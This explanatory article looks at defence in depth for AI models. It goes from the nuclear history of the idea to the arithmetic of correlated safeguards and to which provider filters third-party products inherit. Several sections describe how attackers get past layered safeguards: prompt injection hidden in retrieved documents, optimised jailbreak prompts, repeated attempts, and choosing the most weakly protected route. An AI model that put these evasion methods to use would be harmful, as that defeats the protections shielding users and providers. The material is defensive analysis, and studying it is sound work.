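# Defence in depth for deployed AI systems: safeguards in third-party products and off-platform use

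## What is defence in depth, and how does a deployed model come to be used outside its intended interface?

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, so that its safety never depends on just one. Nuclear engineers adopted the idea, computer security specialists took it up later, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, they screen its inputs and outputs, and they look for signs of abuse afterwards. Each of these safeguards is called a layer, and each can stop or detect misuse that the others miss.

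The developers built most of these layers around their own apps, but much of the use now happens through cloud services, other companies' products, resold or stolen accounts, or copies of the models themselves. Only some of the layers still work in those cases.

### The nuclear origin of the idea

Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the military phrase "defence in depth" to the First World War in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. The French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches to stop an enemy from breaking through the front. During the Second World War, the people in charge of safety at the plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the language. They feared a catastrophic release of radiation and set up "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a second backup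 shutdown system that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. "Defense in depth" seems to have entered the nuclear vocabulary in 1958, again at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* gives the current US definition. A nuclear plant needs several independent and redundant layers to compensate for human error and equipment failure, and its safety must not depend on any single layer, however strong. The layers include access controls, physical barriers, backup safety functions and emergency response. Because emergency response is included, the concept covers limiting the damage from an accident as well as preventing one.

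The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), described a more detailed structure with five levels in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996). Each level after the first takes effect when the one before it fails.

| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high quality in construction and operation |
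| 2 | Detect failures and bring abnormal operation under control | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Built-in safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Keep a severe accident from getting worse and limit its consequences | Additional measures, accident management |
| 5 | Limit the radiological harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant |

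The group put prevention first because a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state. Measures that keep it in that state are therefore more effective and more predictable than measures that deal with the aftermath. The group also said that having several levels does not justify running the plant while one of them is missing. Where independent levels are not feasible, as with a sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel, it asked for extra precautions in materials, inspection and safety margins.

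The scheme is still in use; in 2024 the IAEA published an addendum for small modular reactors, *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*. But Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people had not always used or defined the term consistently. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023) that the number of layers varies by agency, from two (prevention and mitigation) to five.

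### Independence, diversity and redundancy

The number of layers is a poor guide to how well they protect. Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, take three principles from nuclear practice. Redundancy means having backups. Diversity means that the safeguards differ in design, for instance by coming from different manufacturers, so that they don't all share one unnoticed flaw. Independence means that no single weakness or event can make several layers fail together. Engineers call such a weakness or event a common cause.

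The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* uses alarm clocks to illustrate the difference between redundancy and diversity. Someone with an early appointment who sets several clock radios has redundancy, but one power cut stops them all. Adding a wind-up clock and a battery-powered phone provides diversity. All the alarms still fail if the same person mistakenly sets them for seven in the evening, so other family members should set some of them.

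The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan shows what happens when layers of defence are not independent. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 damaged the power lines to the site. The reactors shut down as designed, and the plant had diesel generators for such an emergency, backed up by batteries. Then a tsunami overtopped the sea walls. Gil writes in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* that the water entered the generator room, which was closer to sea level than at other Japanese plants, and flooded some of the batteries too. The plant had redundancy, and even some diversity, since a battery and a diesel engine tend to fail for different reasons, but the same water could reach both.

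The IAEA concluded in its Director General's 2015 report on the Fukushima Daiichi accident that the flood had struck the first three levels of defence at once: the equipment for normal operation, the equipment for returning the plant to a safe state, and the safety systems for accidents. The next level, the means of managing a severe accident, was unavailable because the operators had lost power, instruments and controls. Fuel melted in three reactors. The plant's owner had earlier run trial calculations that came close to the actual flood level, but was still evaluating them when the wave arrived. The IAEA still supported defence in depth after the accident, and asked for more independence, redundancy and diversity at every level and more attention to mitigation.

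The IAEA's advisory group had warned of this danger in 1996, noting that fire, flooding or an earthquake could cause an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Ee and colleagues recall a luckier case, in which an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. The break-up and fall disabled three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch prevented it from detonating. One can read this as a success for layering or as a warning that a single accident can disable most of the layers.

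### Four layers for an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment with an advisory panel from 30 countries, applies defence in depth to AI. Its November 2025 update illustrates the idea with a four-layer "Swiss cheese" diagram, which is also used in aviation safety. Each safeguard is a slice with holes in it, because every known safeguard for AI has flaws, and a misuse gets through only where the holes line up.

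The earliest layer of defence is training. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. They can also train the model to decline harmful requests, often by having people rate its answers and training it on the ratings. Both methods shape the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it generates its outputs.

Deployment safeguards are mostly software around the model. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues list five places where a company can check for problems: the computing hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, the intermediate reasoning that some systems write out before they answer, and the outputs.

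Post-deployment monitoring tracks models and their outputs once they are in circulation. Its tools include watermarks (subtle patterns that mark text or images as machine-made) and records of where content came from. Societal resilience, society's ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harm, backs up these technical measures. Bengio and colleagues include it for completeness but leave discussion of it to a later report.

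The comparison with a nuclear reactor is loose. Societal resilience resembles emergency response outside the plant, but the nuclear levels follow the stages of an accident, while the AI layers follow the stages of a product's life. Nobody can shut down a copied model the way operators shut down a reactor. AI safeguards also face people who deliberately look for weaknesses. Developers of major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 reported that attackers given ten tries could still get past the safeguards about half the time. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attackers got through several layers by targeting each in turn, so the number of layers alone is not enough to judge how safe a system is.

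Where each layer sits matters most when a model is used outside the developer's own app. The effects of training are in the weights, so they are present wherever the model runs, at least until somebody alters it. A classifier works only where somebody runs it. Monitoring depends on who holds the records, which varies with how a request reaches the model.

### From the model provider to the end user

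A model provider trains a model and offers it to others. Two other businesses may operate between the provider and the end user, the person who uses the finished product. One is a platform, a cloud service that hosts models and sells access to them. The other is an application builder, which uses someone else's model to make a product such as a tutoring site or a customer help desk. The provider may not know who the end user is. Each business's software sends requests to the next through an API (application programming interface), the programming connection to a model.

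One company can have several of these roles. In its own app, the model provider has all of them except the end user's. That app is the intended interface, where the provider expects people to use the model and has all of its own safeguards in place.

Suppose someone asks for a text message that appears to come from a bank and urges the customer to confirm a password. The request is suspicious but could be legitimate, since a bank might use such a message to train its staff to recognise fraud.

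In the provider's own app, this person has signed in to an account. The provider can see the account, any payment details and any earlier conversations it has kept. The app adds the provider's standing instructions to the request. A classifier may check the request before it reaches the model, the model either answers or declines, and another classifier may check the answer before the user sees it. If the same account asked yesterday how to imitate the bank's website, the provider can connect the two requests and then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. One company controls all five of the monitoring points that Bengio and colleagues list. The provider loses visibility only when the user copies the message and sends it from a phone.

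The same person could type the same words into a writing assistant for small businesses, which its builder runs on the provider's model through a cloud platform.

The person signs in with the builder, which knows their name or e-mail address and can see the whole conversation. The provider normally sees neither the account nor the person's screen. The builder's software adds its own instructions to the request, for example that the model writes marketing messages, and it may attach documents, shorten the earlier conversation or reword the question. The model may therefore receive something rather different from what the person typed.

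The software sends this package to the platform under the builder's access key. The platform can see which customer is calling, how often, and how much to bill. It also processes the text, though its contract may restrict what it can keep or let its staff read. It usually cannot see which of the builder's users made a given request, because thousands of people's requests may use the same key.

The model then runs on either the platform's machines or the provider's, and its training to refuse applies in both cases. The arrangement between the two companies determines whether the provider's classifiers also run and whether the provider ever sees the text. Some customers have zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. A classifier can still check a message as it passes, but the provider cannot search past messages for patterns later.

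The model's answer goes back to the builder's software, which may filter it, edit it, show it to the user or send it straight to a list of telephone numbers. Only the builder knows what happened to it after that.

No one in this chain has all the relevant information. The builder knows what its product is for and could tell a bank's training department from a stranger with a new account. The provider, if it can see the traffic, may notice similar requests coming through twenty different products, which no single builder could notice. In its own app, the provider has both kinds of information.

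The change of product can also act as a common cause in the engineers' sense, removing several safeguards together. The account checks, the conversation history and the power to close an individual's account all belong to the provider's app, so a request that comes through another company's product bypasses them. The product's builder may or may not have added equivalents. If it has not, the gap would be serious under the nuclear rule that a plant should not run with a level missing, and with AI an ordinary sale of access can create it.

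### The routes out of the intended interface

A route is a way of reaching a model's abilities, and the most ordinary route is a third-party product. This route is usually lawful and welcome to the provider, which earns money from it. The chain can be longer than in the example, because a builder may sell its product to another company that rebrands it, and each resale adds a party between the provider and the end user.

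Resold and stolen access look much the same to the provider. A customer with a valid account lets others use it for a fee, or a thief obtains the credentials and uses them. The requests still go to the provider's service, so refusals and any classifiers there keep working. Safeguards that depend on knowing the customer fail, because the account is in someone else's name. If the provider closes the account, the reseller's clients can move to another.

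Bengio and colleagues point out that AI systems connected to tools can now make purchases, send e-mails and execute code. In the example, a model with access to an e-mail account could send the fake bank message as well as write it. A check on the wording of an answer may miss harm caused by an action, or by a series of actions that each look harmless. Some developers therefore require the user to confirm an agent's plan before it acts. After an incident, investigators also have to establish which system acted and on whose authority, and methods for doing this are still at an early stage.

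A copied model runs entirely outside the provider's service. Most copies are legitimate, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A thief could also steal the weights of a model its developer meant to keep private. The provider's classifiers and account checks do not come with the file, and a skilled person can undo much of the training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These modified models circulate on mainstream hosting sites such as Hugging Face and on dark-web forums, and the original developer cannot control how people use them.

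The last route needs no special access. A person can obtain text, an image or code in the provider's own app, with every layer of defence working, and use it somewhere else. The request may have been innocent when the model answered it, and the harm may depend on what the person adds later. Watermarks and records of origin can help investigators trace such material, but Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fairly simple processing removed or forged them. For the message that poses as a bank, the main remaining defences are the customer distrusting it or the bank stopping the payment.

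## How much protection do added layers give, and when do they give none?

An extra layer can cut successful misuse to a tenth or make no difference. Simple arithmetic shows when to expect each result, and since 2025 several researchers have tested whether its assumptions hold for AI safeguards.

### Layers that fail independently

Suppose a provider protects its app with a classifier on the inputs, the model's own training to refuse, and a classifier on the outputs, and that each of these layers misses 10% of harmful requests. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the later examples that build on them.) Of 1,000 harmful requests, the input classifier lets 100 through, the model answers 10 of those, and the output classifier misses one of the ten answers. Together the three layers miss 0.1%:

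0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If layers fail independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates (the product rule). Several mediocre safeguards can therefore protect better than one excellent one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases.

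The rule assumes that the output classifier catches requests that got past the other two layers as often as it catches harmful requests in general. One reason to doubt this is that many of those requests got through because somebody disguised them well.

A layer also protects only against the kinds of attack it can detect. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, using their own illustrative numbers. When a user types an instruction meant to override the system's rules, the model alone lets 40% of attempts through, and the model with input and output filters lets through 6%. When the instruction is hidden in a document that the system retrieves, the model alone lets 80% through. Adding the input filter lowers this only to 76%, because that filter checks only what the user typed, and adding the output filter lowers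 it to 42%. A request for a document that the user has no right to read passes all three layers every time, and only access control on the document itself stops it. The two filters also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests, whether or not they help against a given attack.

### A weakness that the layers share

Now suppose that one harmful request in fifty is written in a language that causes all three layers to miss it. Each layer still misses 10% of harmful requests overall, but a fifth of its misses now come from these requests.

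Of 1,000 harmful requests, 20 use the neglected language and all of them get through. Each layer misses 80 of the remaining 980, or about 8.2%. The probability that all three miss the same one is 0.082³, which adds about half a request. The combined miss rate is therefore about 2%, about 20 times the rate the product rule gives.

In general, if a share c of requests hits the common weakness and each of n layers misses a share q of the rest, the combined miss rate is

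c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Adding layers shrinks only the second term. In the example, a fourth layer lowers the combined rate from 2.05% to 2.00%, and halving the misses that each layer makes on its own lowers it to 2.01%. Halving the shared weakness instead lowers it to about 1%. Eslamimehr (2026) proves a version of this formula as an upper bound in *SAGE*, which proposes a control system for generative AI, and concludes that a developer cannot demonstrate a combined miss rate of 0.1% while the shared weakness alone may account for 2%, however good the individual layers become.

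According to Eslamimehr, layers commonly share training data, base models, definitions of what is forbidden, and infrastructure. Darapaneni and colleagues add an easily overlooked case, in which a company uses one model to answer questions and another from the same family to check the answers. An input that makes one fail may well make the other fail too.

### Repeated attempts

A miss rate of 0.1% applies to a single try. The chance that 1,000 independent tries all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

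If the provider makes its filters ten times better, so that one try in 10,000 succeeds, the attacker's chance of success over 1,000 tries drops to about 10%. Keeping the current filters but closing the account after five blocked requests lowers the chance to 0.5% per account, without the need to detect anything the filters missed.

The attacker can open more accounts, however, and 200 of them restore the 1,000 tries. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account. Closing accounts achieves little if a new one takes a minute to open, but if each one takes a day and a fresh identity document, opening 200 takes 200 days.

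*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes the time attackers lose to bans in its measure of safeguards. It describes a hypothetical developer that hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and records how many of a set of harmful requests each member gets answered over time. Constant bans would make the results erratic, so the system only tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, which determines how much time to add. The result is a curve of effort against harmful answers rather than a single percentage, and the developer can use it to ask whether a novice would plausibly persist long enough to get those answers.

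Real tries are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. A model that has refused a request will often refuse the identical request again, so plain repetition may succeed less often than the formula predicts, while an attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often. Bengio and colleagues reported a success rate of about half within ten tries, which would correspond to about 7% per try if the tries were independent.

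Repetition can also work against the attacker, because some harmful projects need many successful answers. Suppose a project needs ten, and the safeguards let each one through half the time. With one try per answer, the attacker gets all ten about once in a thousand projects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports a large test of prototype filters, uses a similar model to suggest that the filters could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. The paper presents this model as illustrative, since it assumes independent and equally difficult steps. The advantage also depends on limiting retries. With five tries per answer, the attacker in the ten-answer example would complete the project 73% of the time.

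So limits on attempts matter for both kinds of attack. In another company's product, the provider may be unable to limit one person's attempts, because revoking that company's access key would cut off every user.

### An attacker who can choose the route

Suppose an application builder offers a product that runs on the same model but has only one of the three layers, the training to refuse. A harmful request succeeds 0.1% of the time in the provider's app and 10% of the time in the builder's product. An attacker who can use either will use the product, so the app's two extra layers give no protection against that attacker, and adding a fourth layer to the app wouldn't either.

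| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Provider's app | Third-party product | Attacker who can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers on the app, one on the product | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| A further layer on the app only | 0.01% | 10% | 10% |
| A further layer where both routes meet | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

In the filter test that *Constitutional Classifiers* describes, the successful participants appeared to exploit the rules for grading answers more than weaknesses in the filters. The paper concludes that "attackers tend to target a system's weakest component".

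Many people who misuse a model never look for the easiest route, and the app's layers still protect against them. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful attempts, 900 by people who know only the app and 100 by people who look for the easiest route and find the product. The app lets through about one attempt and the product about ten. A fourth layer on the app would, on average, prevent most of that one success, while halving the product's miss rate would prevent about five. A provider therefore gains less from further strengthening its best-protected route as more attackers look for easier ones.

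A layer placed where the routes meet lowers the risk on each of them. For requests that reach the provider's servers, this could be a classifier that checks all traffic, whichever company's product sent it. In the table, this layer reduces the attacker's best chance from 10% to 1%. But a flaw in the classifier would weaken every route at once, so having it is a poor reason to remove the checks in individual products. The classifier also does nothing about copied models, which run outside the provider's service.

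### How independent are real layers?

In October 2025, Dung and Mai posed this question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to keep an AI system from causing harm. They examined which of seven general failure modes each of seven techniques has. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a more than negligible chance of failing, such as when a system behaves well in training but differently elsewhere.

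Three techniques that are cheap and fit current practice turned out to share almost all their failure modes. The first trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, the second uses ratings from an AI system instead, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three assume that training starts from the same kind of pretrained model and that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Where these assumptions fail, the techniques are likely to fail together. Techniques that work differently, such as altering the model's internal representations of concepts, had a different pattern of weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with uncommon failure modes to a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest.

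They reached these judgements by reasoning, without experiments, and describe the analysis as exploratory. It also isn't fully consistent. Their table lists one technique, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker systems, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and other controls around the model, which they call promising because these work differently. For misuse, the preprint therefore gives a reason not to count three kinds of training as three layers, but it offers little evidence on whether a classifier or an account check would fail along with the training.

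When the online magazine Foom covered the preprint, a reader objected that correlations mean little against an intelligent adversary, who can make failures coincide when they normally would not. The objection is strong for misuse. Unlike a flood, an attacker can search for a request that defeats every layer, and the product rule doesn't account for that search.

Even without such an attacker, some layers miss many of the same harmful actions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) collected 560 harmful actions that an AI agent with access to tools might propose, and tested which ones various safeguards would miss. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match text patterns, and the others were general-purpose chat models acting as judges. Under the product rule, two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. The rules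 missed 13.4% on their own. Combined with one of the same judges, they missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers. The two judges together equal about 1.3 layers, because 1.3 independent layers that each miss 10.5% would together miss roughly 5.2% (0.105 to the power of 1.3 is roughly 0.05). When Yang counted a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, pairs of judges equalled between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and pairs of the rules and a judge equalled between 1.9 and 2.1. By the same measure, the three layers with a shared language weakness in the invented example equal 1.7 layers.

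Buying the judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. A judge's individual accuracy was also a poor predictor of how much it added when combined with others. Yang added a package of extra rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but it stopped no action that a panel of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught nearly all the additional actions those rules caught. Adding the rule layer without these extra rules to a three-judge panel caught 17 to 28 more actions, depending on the judges, while adding a fourth judge caught 0 to 13 more.

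These results support combining different mechanisms, but they don't show that simple rules are a good safeguard. The rule layer missed 53% of a set of cases from fields that the rules did not cover. Yang did not test attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and anyone who knows which text patterns the rules look for can try to avoid them. The tests found no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, but this does not prove that the two are independent.

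### Partly correlated layers still help

It would be a mistake to conclude that correlated layers are useless. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation r between their misses, the combined miss rate is exactly

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If both layers miss 10% and r is 0, the combined miss rate is 1%, as the product rule predicts. If r is 1, the rate is 10% and the second layer adds nothing. At r = 0.5 it is 5.5%, so the second layer still stops almost half of what the first one misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) makes the same point, that "correlation shrinks that gain without removing it." Yang's two judges are close to r = 0.5.

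They also show that an added safeguard can give little protection in practice. They tested seven safeguards on an older open-weight model, attacking each one with prompts that a search program had optimised against it. Without safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. A classifier built to judge harmful content reduced this to 3%. Another safeguard, which queries the model several times with slightly altered text, reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference.

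Safeguards' misses can be correlated even without a shared flaw, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose two filters have nothing in common, but each misses 2% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, and one harmful request in six is hard. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Together they miss 4.2%, about four times the 1% given by the product rule, and nearly all of those misses are hard requests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, request difficulty explained 71% of the correlation among the safeguards other than the content classifier. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted misses.

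Replacing a supplier may remove a flaw the layers share, but it won't make hard requests easier to judge. For those requests, a developer needs a layer that uses other information, such as who is asking or what the same account did yesterday.

### Why real miss rates are hard to measure

All these formulas need miss rates as inputs, and a safeguard's miss rate depends on the attacker. One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test measured how improbable a prompt's wording was. It blocked every prompt that ended in an optimised string of odd characters, but none of a hundred that the search program had composed from fluent sentences. The content classifier that had let 3% of attacks succeed let through 19% when the attacker was instead a model rewriting its own prompts, even though this attacker used a thirtieth of the search effort.

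Testing the layers one at a time is also misleading. An attacker may get the same dangerous information past each of two safeguards separately without finding a single prompt that passes both. The complete system may also behave in ways that no separate test reveals. Wherever Alotaibi and Ahmed's data allowed a clear comparison, the full set of safeguards let through more than expected from the separate results. It also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, against an expected 60%.

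The measured miss rate also depends on who grades the responses and what counts as a miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an AI grader, which changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated pairs of identical questions. Of 618 responses, most of them difficult cases, a human reviewer judged 494 harmful and the automated graders judged 402 harmful. In Yang's study, one judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. That judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it counts as a failure to stop the action. The choice between these definitions reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and the right one depends on whether there is a human to review the referrals.

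Measuring a low miss rate takes a large test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 representative attempts with no misses. Yang's five safeguards all failed together on two of the 560 actions, too few to give more than a rough range for how often this happens. In live use, the provider can't count all its misses, because it learns of misuse that no layer detected only if the harm comes to light later.

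A measured rate can also go out of date. Clymer and colleagues note that effectiveness can change after release as more adversaries try the system, and they want testing to continue throughout deployment. The model can change too. Yang requested one version of a judge and received another in 50 of 112 batches, usually with no sign of the switch except a field in the log. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that the same safeguards in a different order form a different system, so earlier estimates do not transfer. A provider's test of its own app is therefore weak evidence about a third-party product whose builder has dropped, rearranged or added layers.

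## Which safeguards does a third-party product inherit from the model it uses?

A product built on someone else's model inherits the safeguards inside the model and some of those on the provider's servers. It does not inherit the safeguards in the provider's app, so the application builder has to replace them or do without. The table shows this breakdown for a builder that buys access directly from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

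| Safeguard | Always on | Builder can switch on or change | Builder must create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Further training, where the provider sells it | Tests of the retrained model |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | No | Nothing | Instructions suited to the product |
| Classifiers | For a few dangerous subjects, on some models | General moderation tools | Software that acts on the results |
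| Age and account checks | On the builder's account only | User identifiers sent with each request | Log-in, age checks, bans |
| User reporting | No | Nothing | A way to report, and staff to read the reports |
| Human review | Of some flagged traffic | Nothing | Review of what the product produces |

### Refusals and standing instructions

The model's training to refuse applies to every request, and no setting turns it off. The model may still answer the request for a fake bank message differently in the small-business writing assistant, because the builder has instructed it to write marketing messages and a bank's message to its customers looks more ordinary in that setting.

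When a provider improves the system prompt for its own app, products that send their own prompts don't get the improvement. They also don't get anything the provider adds to the app's screen. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a banner that Anthropic put in its app during the 2024 US election to send people with election questions to authoritative sources. A tutoring site running on Claude would have needed its own banner. Anthropic can also add instructions during a conversation, for instance when a classifier suspects that the user wants to produce spam. Its account doesn't specify whether it does this for requests from other companies' products.

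A builder can also add protection that the provider's app lacks. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a system prompt that limits topic and tone. It also suggests replacing the open text box with a menu, or returning only material that the builder has checked. A help desk bot that can only return existing support articles can't write a fake bank message. A narrow third-party product may therefore be safer than the provider's own chat app, which has to accept almost any question.

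### Classifiers on the provider's servers

OpenAI began sorting requests to GPT-5 by risk when it introduced the model, according to its *Safety checks*. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by e-mail. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the customer loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI may also delay an answer to a particular user while it runs more checks, and it withholds answers that fail.

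OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra automated checks in ChatGPT, in the coding tool Codex and in the API. The checks run at a point shared by all three, so an attacker gains less by moving from ChatGPT to another company's product built on the API.

Which safety classifiers a product inherits from Anthropic depends on the model it uses. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with safety classifiers that can decline a request, including Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Since the Claude 4 models, classifiers have also been able to stop an API answer partway through, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. But Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers that Fable 5 has, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

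When a classifier blocks a builder's request, the builder can usually still get an answer by sending it to another Claude model. Anthropic's own products switch to a less capable model automatically unless the user turns this off, while a builder using the API has to set up the switch. Switching makes sense if the danger comes from what the stronger model can do, or if many of the blocked requests are harmless. In its own products, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, in subjects such as biology where its classifiers make the fewest mistakes. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks by making repeated attempts more expensive.

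For most other harms, the builder has to add a filter. OpenAI's moderation tool is free and checks text and images, though not audio. It only returns scores, so the builder's software has to block the content, refer it to a person or act against the account. Anthropic also offers free filters, but builders have to contact the company to get them, according to Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*. Added filters matter for the fake bank message because it has nothing to do with biology and a check for cyberattacks may not recognise it, so the model's own training may be the only inherited layer that can stop it.

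Some detection exists only in the provider's own products. Anthropic said in 2025 that it checks images uploaded to its own products against databases of known child sexual abuse material, using digital fingerprints of the files. A company that builds a photo app on Claude has to arrange its own checks. OpenAI lets approved organisations use a separate classifier for child sexual abuse images, and forbids developers from sending known abuse material to its general moderation tool.

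### Accounts and age

The provider checks the builder's account and leaves the builder to check its users. OpenAI advises builders to generally make users register and log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity document reduces risk further. Anthropic suggests that builders consider requiring users to have an account.

A product inherits the model provider's rules about children but no means of applying them, so the builder has to find out which of its users are children. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November, forbid exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content, and OpenAI's business terms forbid customers to let minors use its services without a parent's consent. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has additional guidelines for products that serve minors.

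OpenAI offers a partial substitute for knowing who the user is. With each request, the builder can include a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for one person but conceals their name. OpenAI can then block that person without cutting off the product's other users.

A blocked user could evade the block by opening another account with the builder and getting a new identifier, so OpenAI asks builders to prevent this. A mistaken block is also hard to reverse, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. However, it warns that if an organisation has not supplied them, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access because of suspicious cyber requests.

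### Two products on OpenAI's technology, with different ways to report harm

The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, documented a safeguard missing from Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024). My AI ran on the same OpenAI technology as ChatGPT. ChatGPT users could report harmful answers to OpenAI, but My AI users could report them within the product only to Snapchat.

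Anyone could use the feedback form on OpenAI's website, but a My AI user would first have had to learn that it used OpenAI's model and then search for the form. OpenAI did not require builders to pass on the reports they received. Google Play, the Android app store, required generative AI apps to have a reporting function, but it did not require builders to provide one on their websites or to forward reports to the model's developer.

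Snapchat could act on a report by changing its own product or removing a user. Only OpenAI could retrain the model or compare the report with complaints about other products, but it might never receive the report. The arrangement is weakest when the builder is breaking the provider's rules, because the builder has no incentive to forward a complaint about itself.

The reporting gap remains for ordinary API products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) let people report customised versions of ChatGPT through a function inside ChatGPT. For other companies' products, OpenAI advises that users should generally have an easy way to report problems to the builder, and that a person should monitor the reports.

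### What builders have to do, in 2024 and now

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, published its first review, *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, in February 2024. The review described the developers' safeguards in their own products as minimal and their safety requirements for third parties as "almost nonexistent". Microsoft was the exception, because its service for OpenAI's models included a mandatory content filter. Other companies mostly recommended safety measures in general terms.

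The follow-up six months later examined the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. All six offered content filters, but none had made the changes the first report recommended. The follow-up asked for filters that are on by default, reports that go to both the builder and the developer, regular public figures on how often each company finds and punishes violations, and clearer instructions for builders. Both reviews relied on public documents, so they cover the companies' stated requirements but not how often third-party products caused harm or what the companies enforced in private.

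OpenAI used to control third-party products more closely. The change log in its usage policies shows that until October 2022, builders had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications. The following month, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. From 20 November 2026, it will again require prior approval for services that give others direct access to its models, but applications that use a model only for their own features will be exempt.

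Human review has become a firmer requirement for some products. The new OpenAI policy forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as credit, housing, employment and medicine. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* requires human oversight and disclosure of AI involvement for legal, financial and employment uses whose outputs reach consumers, but exempts dealings between businesses. Under both policies, the product's builder has to provide the reviewers.

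OpenAI also gives builders a financial incentive to keep filters on. It promises to cover certain claims that an output infringed intellectual property, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. This promise doesn't give builders a reason to guard against the use of their products for fraud or weapons.

Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have added checks for a few of the most dangerous subjects, and builders cannot opt out of them. General filters are still optional for builders who buy directly from either company. Microsoft comes closer to the think tank's main request, which is a filter that stays on unless someone justifies turning it off.

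### Buying the same model through a cloud platform

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and others through Foundry, a service on its Azure cloud. By default, all the models there except audio ones come with filters for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and attempts to override a product's instructions. A builder that buys an OpenAI model directly has to add a comparable filter itself.

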